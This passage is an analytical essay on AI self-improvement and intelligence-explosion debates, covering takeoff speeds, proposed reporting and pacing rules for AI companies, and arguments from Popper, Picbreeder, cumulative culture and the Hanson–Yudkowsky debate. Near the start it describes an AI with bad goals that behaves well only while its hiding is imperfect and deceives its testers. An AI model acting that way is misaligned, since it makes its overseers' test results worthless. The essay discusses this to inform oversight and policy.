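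Even continuous progress could be too fast to leave enough time to respond. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of a growth model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. That is gradual by the standards of the debate, but most governments would struggle to pass and enforce a new law in that time.

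A small change in design could also have a large effect. Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain, which is not very different from a chimpanzee's but has allowed humans to change the planet. Christiano replies that natural selection was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, so that ability could jump when it appeared as a by-product. AI companies work directly on usefulness, so he expects it to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a small change can open up many abilities at once, whatever was being selected for. Christiano's reply seems right about the abilities that companies measure and sell. It is less reassuring about abilities that nobody is trying to produce, such as skill at deceiving the people who run the tests.

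That ability would create a third problem, because the meaning of a test result can change. Suppose an AI system with bad goals can hide most of a forbidden action but not all of it. Its operators would catch it, so it has a reason to behave well, and its test results look good. If it becomes slightly better at hiding, that reason disappears. Its behaviour could then change overnight even though its capability grew smoothly, and the builders would have learned nothing useful from the earlier good results.

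### Reporting from inside the companies

Even if builders see the change coming, other people may not, because companies use their newest systems internally first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) tries to deal with this problem. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Clune. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues say such an explosion is possible, based on preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence. They ask governments to find out what is going on and to prepare ways of slowing it, but they don't ask companies to wait for a better theory.

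They want companies to report three kinds of information:

- Some of it would help estimate how likely an explosion is, such as how far computing power, data and long training runs hold progress back.
- Some would help detect the start of one, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which training becomes more efficient.
- The rest concerns control, including how a company decides to give AI systems a larger part in its research, who checks their work, and what has gone wrong.

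To slow AI development, governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They could also develop ways to check that rivals are keeping to an agreement. Chan and colleagues stress that governments have to prepare these measures in advance, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an explosion began.

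People who hold this view already have some of the figures they want. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work done by AI systems with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in just five months, between March and August 2026. AI that is merely good at improving AI seems to have arrived, and people are measuring it, much as Christiano expected.

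A calculation in the paper suggests how hard it might be to keep up. It uses the returns to research, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with wide uncertainty. If AI systems did all the research, returns stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks, for a total of 17 months.

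An inspector who read a report every three months would see less than one doubling in the first report. In a report on the last three months of the 17 months, the inspector would see almost four doublings, which is more than a tenfold improvement since the previous report. Even if quarterly reports had been adequate for a year, that experience would give the inspector no warning that they were about to become useless. Reports would have to come more often as progress sped up, and r determines how much more often.

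A milder version of the same approach is to prepare for several outcomes at once. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a paper from the research organisation RAND that advises the United States to keep its options open because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. The paper recommends spending money now on emergency plans, technology for verifying agreements and ways to see what AI developers are doing.

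### Keeping a slow step in the loop

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, would rather keep people involved in every round of improvement. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes that companies build AI to do research with people instead of in place of them, so that each makes the other better at it. They recommend treating collaboration like any other skill, by designing benchmarks for it and then training models to score well on them, as companies have done with coding. The benchmarks would cover all of research, from choosing problems and designing experiments to working out why something failed.

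Weston and Foerster think this would be faster as well as safer. Past breakthroughs often paired a new method with new data, as when the neural network AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before they found each pair, and better help should shorten the search. It could also help with theory, because people who take part in every improvement have a chance to understand it before the next one, and so to build up knowledge of how the system grows.

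The claim about speed looks like the weak point. It holds only while people's contributions outweigh the time they take, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Anthropic has warned that human review will hold back AI development if people can't read code as fast as its models write it. Competing companies would then have more reason to cut the human step than any other.

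Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that AI companies must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely, but that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models generally.

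The speed limit is a waiting period. Amodei doesn't object to companies using AI for routine parts of building AI, as they already do to make calculations on their chips more efficient, but he does object to models building their successors with no human intervention or understanding. To separate the two, he suggests that a significantly more capable model should not help improve later ones for its first 60 to 90 days, and that a government agency should be able to extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

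The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Through embedded evaluation, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

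A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, and enforcing it requires no theory of intelligence. With a 14-day wait, the loop from one new model to the next can run at most 26 times a year, however good the models become. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds and a 90-day wait four. A 14-day wait changes little while a training run can take three months or more, but it would start to matter if the loop shrank to a few days.

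The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that control is lost after six more generations of models, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would add almost a year and a half. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. The rule also has gaps, since it binds only one company, does not stop older models from doing research, and does not limit how much each generation can improve on the last.

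The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this view rests on faith in "operational excellence" with moderate caution. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that the same will be true of much stronger ones.

### Does choosing what to measure take a theory?

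A critic can object that measurement always relies on more theory than this view suggests. Someone has to decide what to measure and which results mean that work should stop, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some idea of how capabilities grow. For example, Chan and colleagues ask how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour because they need the answer to estimate r, and few people would think to ask that without a growth model.

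World output shows how a poorly chosen measure could mislead. It was a natural choice for Christiano, who expected AI to transform the whole economy gradually. But Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because the research is digital and its success is often easy to measure. If so, a government watching for world output to double in four years could miss the change it was trying to detect.

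A more basic problem with a speed limit on capabilities is that there is no agreed way to measure the speed. Software can improve by doing the same tasks with less computation or by doing tasks it couldn't do before, and Chan and colleagues say they don't know how to weigh one against the other. They also leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over the risks, the timing and even the possibility of recursive improvement. This makes it difficult to agree on red lines, the limits that should trigger a strong response when a system crosses them.

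Defenders of measurement can reasonably reply that builders don't need a theory to see that some quantities matter. The Cornish engineers needed no physics to know they should count bushels of coal, because coal was what the mines paid for. Builders of AI can likewise ask whether anyone understands the last change, whether they can still reverse it, and whether testers will finish with one model before the next arrives. A company could promise to stop whenever the answer to any of these questions was no, without knowing r or forecasting anything.

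That rule would protect people from a process that moves too fast for its testers, but not from a single step that takes a system from harmless to dangerous, because every answer could be yes until the step was over. To rely on the rule, a builder has to believe that each step adds little capability compared with what the system would still need to become dangerous. This is Christiano's premise again, a claim about how capability grows.

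## The view that growing capability cannot be foreseen

Some people argue that a system makes discoveries as its capabilities grow, and that nobody can know what a discovery will lead to before someone makes it. They therefore doubt that what builders learn from today's systems will still apply to the next ones. Builders who want a theory first and builders who test as they go both assume that it will.

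The arguments for this view come from the philosophy of history, science fiction, a website where people breed pictures, and the theory of computation. They differ in what they show cannot be foreseen, and a builder may not need to foresee all of it.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper was arguing against people who claimed to have found scientific laws of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument, from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core has three steps:

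1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. He conceded that this was not a strict proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results.

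The argument seems to carry over to a system that grows by discovering better designs for itself. But it rules out knowing what the discoveries will be, not how fast they will come. For decades, chip makers planned around a steady doubling of transistors per chip without knowing which inventions would make it possible. Popper also allowed for predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A theory of capability dynamics could make predictions of this kind, for example that progress speeds up as long as returns to research stay above 1 and nothing else slows it down.

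Self-improving systems complicate this, because some of their discoveries change the rate of discovery. Suppose a system finds a training procedure that makes every later round ten times as productive. Its growth from then on depends on a discovery nobody could have described beforehand. In a large industry, thousands of small inventions may average out to a steady trend, but a single loop that rewrites its own improver offers fewer inventions to average over. So Popper's argument is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts of improving ability, even where capability has grown steadily so far.

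His proof is also about predicting one's own results, so it does not rule out predicting a weaker mind, as teachers do when they anticipate a pupil's mistakes. Builders have a harder problem when the system knows more than they do.

### Predicting a stronger player

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, quotes the editor John Campbell's reply: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that extrapolation breaks down when intelligences greater than ours appear.

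The article uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov at chess. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So its programmers had to give up the ability to predict them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same point to agents that build their own successors or modify their own code.

But the programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win. The first article illustrates the value of this knowledge with an imaginary second program, RandomBlue. Suppose there are 20 legal moves and an observer, who has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, gives each a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same chances. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is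 probably a good one she overlooked, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Yudkowsky gives an example in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. To predict that, he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city.

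A builder of advanced AI may be much less sure of the first of these, since training shapes a system's goals only indirectly. It also matters whether the system is confined. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Nobody can be as sure of the limits on an agent that writes software and has access to the internet.

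A more basic limit of the chess case is that the players' strength is already known. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent should score about 76 percent, and one rated 400 points higher should score about 91 percent. But ratings are calculated from past games, so they don't show how strong the next version of a program will be. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997, even though its goal was the same. Builders can foresee that a much stronger system will probably achieve its goals, but chess doesn't help them predict how soon they will have one.

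### Picbreeder and the stepping stones

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that people rarely reach an ambitious goal by aiming at it, because the steps that lead there seldom resemble it. If this is true of AI, builders can't list in advance the capabilities that lead to a highly capable system, or tell from a system's scores whether it is on the way to becoming one.

Their best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007 and is described in Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011). Each picture came from its own small neural network, which used the position of each point to compute how it should look. Users picked the pictures they liked from a small set, and the program randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next set. It also added parts to the networks over time, so the pictures could become more complex. Users could publish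 a picture for anyone else to continue breeding from. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published pictures, including recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. The average picture had 151 generations of breeding behind it, whereas a single user of such a program usually tires after 10 to 20.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how one of these pictures changed Stanley's career. He was breeding from an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car, and he soon had a picture of a car. He would never have chosen the alien if he had been looking for a car. In slides for a later workshop, Stanley drew a general lesson: "You can only find things by not looking for them."

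Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They used six pictures from Picbreeder as targets for the same breeding program. A formula replaced the user and scored each new picture by how closely it matched the target, point by point. They ran the program 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures each.

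| Target | Generations to the original | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Users had reached the Skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 in all, while each failed run went through 4.5 million. Woolley and Stanley explain the failure by the Skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A formula that rewards resemblance to a skull discards these, and a more accurate formula would discard them even more reliably. Even the runs that matched the Crescent produced more complicated networks, which needed about 20 functions on average to draw it, while the original had 7.

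This striking result doesn't show that people reach a goal more easily by ignoring it. Nobody had set out to breed the Skull, and Picbreeder would have seemed just as successful if it had produced a walrus instead. Woolley and Stanley accept that the site's users bred the Skull only once, and that breeding it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. Picbreeder reliably produced interesting pictures of some kind, which is little help to a builder who wants something specific, such as a system that does research safely.

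The failure also depended on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, aimed for the Skull again using gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights slightly at each step, in the direction that reduces the error. With a network of fixed structure, it reproduced the Skull exactly.

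Inside, however, the bred network mostly kept separate features of the picture separate, while the trained one had split them into redundant pieces and tangled the pieces together. When the researchers changed individual weights, the bred network was far better at producing sensible variations of the picture. So two systems with identical output can differ in how easily they could be improved, much as AM's results gave no sign that Canonize was a dead end. It is still a hypothesis that large AI models have the same disorder, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's way of searching is superior.

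Replacing a formula with a better judge can also help. In *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), Google's Gemini model chose which evolving shapes to keep based on a named target. The process reached a fly's head, with Gemini focusing on the compound eyes and antennae, but a chameleon was much harder to reach. Some runs could settle into highly organised spirals that could not grow legs or heads.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, had AI models that can see images play Picbreeder without targets, as people had. The models' pictures were less varied and less evocative than people's. One line of people's pictures went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The models also arrived at a car, but by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Unplanned discovery seems to depend on the ability to recognize promising oddities, which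 an AI that directs its own development may lack.

In Picbreeder, the number of generations behind a picture correlated strongly with the size of its network (about 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match) but hardly at all with how highly users rated the picture (0.09). These figures suggest that someone could have forecast the networks' complexity quite accurately and still known little about whether users would like the pictures. Builders of AI have the same problem if the quantity they can forecast isn't the ability they care about.

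### Yampolskiy on the limits of computation

Yampolskiy looks for limits on what any computer can do. Today's machines are nowhere near some of the limits he lists, such as the physical limit on how much computation a given amount of matter can perform.

Rice's theorem is the limit that matters most for forecasting. Turing had shown that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Yampolskiy applies the theorem to intelligence, arguing that a system searching all possible programs for a smarter successor would have no test for one that works in every case.

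The theorem rules out a single test that works on every program, but there can still be tests that work on a particular class. For example, no test can tell whether any given program will stop, but a program will always stop if each of its loops runs a fixed number of times. Programmers of safety-critical systems often accept this restriction so that they can check their work. Yampolskiy grants that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem. A self-improving system might leave the class when it rewrites itself. Its builders could make it reject any successor outside the class, though this would also rule out some good ones. The difficulty is finding a class in which the important properties are predictable. Today's language models do a fixed amount of computation for each token they produce, but this reveals very little about what they can do.

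Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would show that no pupil ever learns anything, because it confuses capability with the ability to learn.

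A result he cites from Matt Mahoney is more interesting because it is itself a forecast about growth. If a program improves itself with no input from outside, anyone could specify its millionth version by giving the first version and the number one million, which takes about 20 binary digits. So even after a million rounds the program has gained very little information. But with enough computation, a program can gain a great deal of skill while gaining little information in this sense. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

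Yampolskiy stresses how much is unknowable, yet he conjectures that all self-improving systems that aim for superintelligence will converge on the same design, wherever they start. He reasons that if intelligence has a maximum, several systems will probably reach it by different routes. Each will then shrink its code to run faster, until it is the smallest program with that level of ability. He allows that the systems may not converge if intelligence has no maximum, if several programs tie for smallest, or if some systems specialise in different environments.

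If the conjecture is true, people can know where growth ends without knowing the path it takes. But the limits of computation count against it. No general method can find the smallest program for a given job, and the smallest program is often slow, so a system seeking speed might well make its code longer. The conjecture also covers only the end of the process and gives no dates, so it would be little help to a builder deciding whether to run the next round.

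### Keep many lines open, or do not build?

People who doubt that anyone can foresee where growth leads have drawn opposite conclusions about what to do.

If growing capability cannot be foreseen, one response is to keep many lines of development open. Secretan and colleagues found that the top-rated pictures on Picbreeder had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for all pictures, so it made sense to promote them. But each picture had at most one parent, so only about 37 percent of the top-rated pictures had a top-rated parent. If the site had bred only from top-rated pictures, it would have lost most of the rest. Secretan and colleagues concluded that the site should keep every picture. Woolley and Stanley similarly suggest judging a search method by the variety of its discoveries instead of by how often it hits a chosen target. Builders of self-improving AI could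 likewise keep weaker versions as possible ancestors, as some self-modifying agents already do by archiving their past versions.

The other conclusion is that nobody should build self-improving AI. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper left open whether people should permit machines to improve themselves. He has since argued that nobody should develop advanced AI without proof that people can control it, and he doubts that such a proof is possible. Yudkowsky also wants development to stop, but because he thinks the outcome is predictable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that people can't predict each action of a far more capable system with the wrong goals, but they expect it to defeat humanity, much as a chess program defeats a novice.

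The choice depends heavily on how much harm a failed line can do. A bad picture on Picbreeder did no harm, so more lines meant more discoveries. But if each line of AI development had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 lines would have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that competition made the arrival of superhuman intelligence inevitable, but that people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and could make it go less badly. They can use that freedom only if some starting points lead to better outcomes than others and they can tell beforehand which ones do. Builders who wanted to try would need at least a rough theory of how growth depends on where it starts.

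## The view that societies, not single machines, become more intelligent

Vinge, Lenat and Yudkowsky all asked how one system might grow. People who hold the fourth view think this is the wrong thing to study, because intelligence builds on itself across people, tools and institutions, and an AI system is one more part of that whole. Even a brilliant person who grew up alone, without language, books or tools, could not design a computer, because engineers rely on work they inherit from millions of other people. On this view, a builder who wants to know how fast capabilities will grow needs a theory of innovation, since even a perfect theory of one machine's mind would leave out most of what determines that speed.

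### The ratchet

Researchers who study human evolution call this process cumulative culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but can't slip back. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* explains that each generation keeps the better changes, drops the worse ones, and often passes on more than any one generation could have produced. No single person has to know everything the group knows. *The origins of human cumulative culture* gives the example of a BaYaka population in Congo whose members knew 32 medicinal plants between them, though nobody knew them all.

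The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made a mathematical model of the ratchet. Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, cite it to show that a group's skills can improve even if no individual ever switches to a better method. In the model, each of N learners copies the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount a, but copies vary, with a spread b, and a few turn out better than the original. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by:

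change in skill = b × (ln N + 0.58) − a

The loss from poor copying, a, is the same in any group. The gain is larger in a bigger group, because its best member is likely to be further above the average. If a is seven times b, the loss and gain balance at about 600 people, so a group of 300 would gradually lose the skill and a group of 1,200 would gradually improve it. This threshold is like von Neumann's critical size, but for a community instead of a machine. Archaeologists disagree about how well the model fits the historical record. The model also assumes that learners can tell who is most skilled, which is easy with canoes but much harder with scientific theories.

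### An experiment with a puzzle box

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues compared how groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys dealt with the same puzzle box. Pushing a door aside released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. Each stage became possible only after someone had completed the one before. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly good stickers for the children, who were three and four years old.

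| | Number tested | Hours with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22, then 18 a year later | 53 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers tested four more groups of chimpanzees, each with one female they had trained to open all three stages. These groups did little better, so having a skilled chimpanzee to watch was not enough.

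The children worked on the box together. They instructed each other 23 times, with remarks such as "push that button there", copied each other's moves, and gave away stickers they had won 215 times. Dean and colleagues saw no instruction among the chimpanzees or capuchins, and none of these animals chose to give food away. All 15 children who reached stage 3 had received at least one of these kinds of support, and none of the 11 children who received no support got that far. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on a set of social abilities that chimpanzees and capuchins lack or have only weakly.

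But they had not tested any children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each, and 9 of them reached stage 3 without help. In the original groups, 27 children had completed at least the first stage, compared with 16 of the children working alone. Of the children who completed the first stage, about 56 percent reached the last one in both settings (15 of 27 in groups and 9 of 16 alone). Working in a group seems to have helped children begin more than it helped them build on what they had found.

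Reindl and colleagues point out that researchers use "cumulative culture" in two senses. Some mean any process in which people repeatedly improve a skill and pass it on. Others also require the result to be beyond what any individual could invent alone. The puzzle box task meets only the looser definition, at least for children of this age. The fourth view needs the stricter one, because if a single mind could invent everything alone, a builder could ignore the society around it. History offers better evidence of cumulative culture in this stricter sense, since nobody has ever invented a computer chip from scratch.

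Even the stricter definition may not set humans apart as clearly as it once seemed to. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found that bees could learn to open a two-step puzzle box from other bees that people had trained. Because the solution came from people, the experiment doesn't show that bees can add to the knowledge they receive.

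### Hanson's tool company

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a series of blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which chooses a set of tools useful for improving each other, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly. He thought that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

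Hanson's real-world example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. This seemed an ideal start for an UberTool. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if they could have traveled through time to see modern software. He argued that a few big ideas are not enough, because a tool becomes good through countless minor discoveries, mostly made by the many people who build and use it. He asked why a small team of AI minds should expect to do better.

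Yudkowsky replied that the difference was recursion, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better computer mouse did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the system that does the designing.

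Both men accepted that one competitor can pull far ahead if little information leaks to rivals and if quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson called "lumpy" design. So they differed largely on how lumpy intelligence is. The history of AI since then partly supports each of them. A few general methods, scaled up, replaced a great deal of work on special cases, which looks lumpy. But to turn those methods into today's language models, companies needed vast amounts of text written by millions of people and chips from a worldwide industry.

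### Is a brain useless without its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for neural networks, went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system, and that it is a mistake to imagine a brain in a jar that can become arbitrarily intelligent by itself. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild, outside human culture, never develop human intelligence. In his view, much of what people can do depends on things outside their heads, including notes, tools and other people.

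He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred from it that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular tasks.

Yudkowsky's point-by-point response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017, answers the theorem convincingly. It uses the example of predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. If every possible sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would be no better than guessing. But if coins have steady biases, the rule adapts to any of them, while a rule that always gives heads a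 73 percent chance works for only one. One method can therefore be much more general than another in the actual world, just as human intelligence, which has taken people to the Moon, is more general than an octopus's.

The point about culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the board game Go. A talented person who reinvented Go strategy alone would lose to any serious player, because good players learn from centuries of other people's games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo also began by learning from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself for three days, without using any of the knowledge that human players had accumulated.

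How far this applies beyond Go is uncertain. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the winner without an experiment. A system that tried to replace the society of chemists in the same way would need to run chemical experiments, which take as long as the reactions do. Designing AI falls in between, because most of it happens on computers but a large training run still takes months.

Yudkowsky also wrote that it makes little practical difference whether an AI system is a hundred agents or one, if it behaves coherently from the outside. This is reasonable when judging what a finished system could do to the world. It is less helpful to a builder who wants to know how fast the system will grow, because a hundred agents may find things that one would miss.

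### Tools that build tools

In an interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet granted that self-improving systems are real. He expects them to slow down because "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes the same case at greater length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He points out that people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones, and that these tools already do things no unaided person could. He quotes a 2010 argument by Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science fiction writer, that the chip maker Intel was already a self-improving superintelligence. Its engineers designed chips with computers, and faster chips gave them faster computers for designing the next ones. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger.

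Intel's loop always depended on its engineers, and the new chips did not improve their brains. If AI systems replace the engineers, that limit disappears. Vinding answers that other limits would soon take its place. Even with a million times as many agents writing better software, factories and electricity would limit progress, and those depend on nearly everything else people make. So he thinks asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sharply accelerated before, but thinks recent trends give reason to doubt that it will do so again.

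He may be right about the long run, but his view could still give a builder false comfort. Software could improve a great deal on existing chips before the shortage of new ones stopped it, and a brief burst of progress might be enough to create dangerous capabilities.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, even if AI did all the research. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he admits he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate depends on a model of research returns, so it is a claim about how innovation grows, the kind the fourth view requires.

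Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold a position that is easily confused with Naam's. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but the effects to follow slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Some of their colleagues would conclude from this that little will change. Kapoor and colleagues instead want to ask whether drug testing could become faster too, and they have founded a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. They also want society to become more resilient, because they expect powerful models to be widely available whatever any one company does.

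Their argument matters a great deal to a hospital or a government. It is much less useful to the builder of a self-improving AI for predicting the next model, because a company can use its own AI for research without a clinical trial. Kapoor and colleagues treat the use of AI to improve AI as a separate question that needs its own tests.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall's 2007 paper applies the social argument to the builder's question. Programs such as AM and Eurisko had stalled, which supported those who dismissed unlimited self-improvement as a fallacy. Hall asked whether the limit on self-improvement disappears above some level of learning ability, which he called "universality". Matching human intelligence might not be enough to reach it. People might build an AI as capable as themselves, and that AI might build another just as capable, without any of them building a better one.

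One argument against universality is that the learners we know of have limits. Chimpanzees learn many things but will never build even a chimp-level AI. Individual people learn quickly when young and then level off, and none has ever improved without limit. A more theoretical argument is that any learner has to make assumptions about what it is likely to find. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but rule out more of what it could ever learn, so a learner quick enough to be useful may always be too narrow to be universal.

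Against this, Hall notes that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, as AM did at its early concepts, because more complex organisms offer far more possible changes to search. Evolution continued, so something kept the search manageable. He also thinks a small difference between minds can matter enormously. Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than those of modern humans, but by his account their technology stayed nearly the same for 100,000 years.

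Hall finds the argument from science most compelling. An individual scientist has a limited memory, gets stuck in a way of thinking and eventually dies. These limits affect the scientific community less. Its members make different assumptions, so when one approach fails, somebody else may be trying the right one. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that it requires a community of AI systems as capable as research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than people feared.

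Hall's argument is weak where it concludes that only a community can achieve open-ended learning. His one working example shows only that a community is sufficient, and he allows that a more elegant mechanism might exist. A community of machines also would not have to work at the pace of a human one. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software could run a thousand times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost, and produce a lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

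Hall also predicted that "early human-level AIs will be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because getting computers to write programs was one of the least developed parts of AI. He was half right about secretaries, since language models draft letters and summarise meetings. But the same models learned to program at about the same time, and by May 2026 they were writing most of Anthropic's merged code. Regular driverless freight runs on American public highways began only in 2025, years after programmers started using AI assistants.

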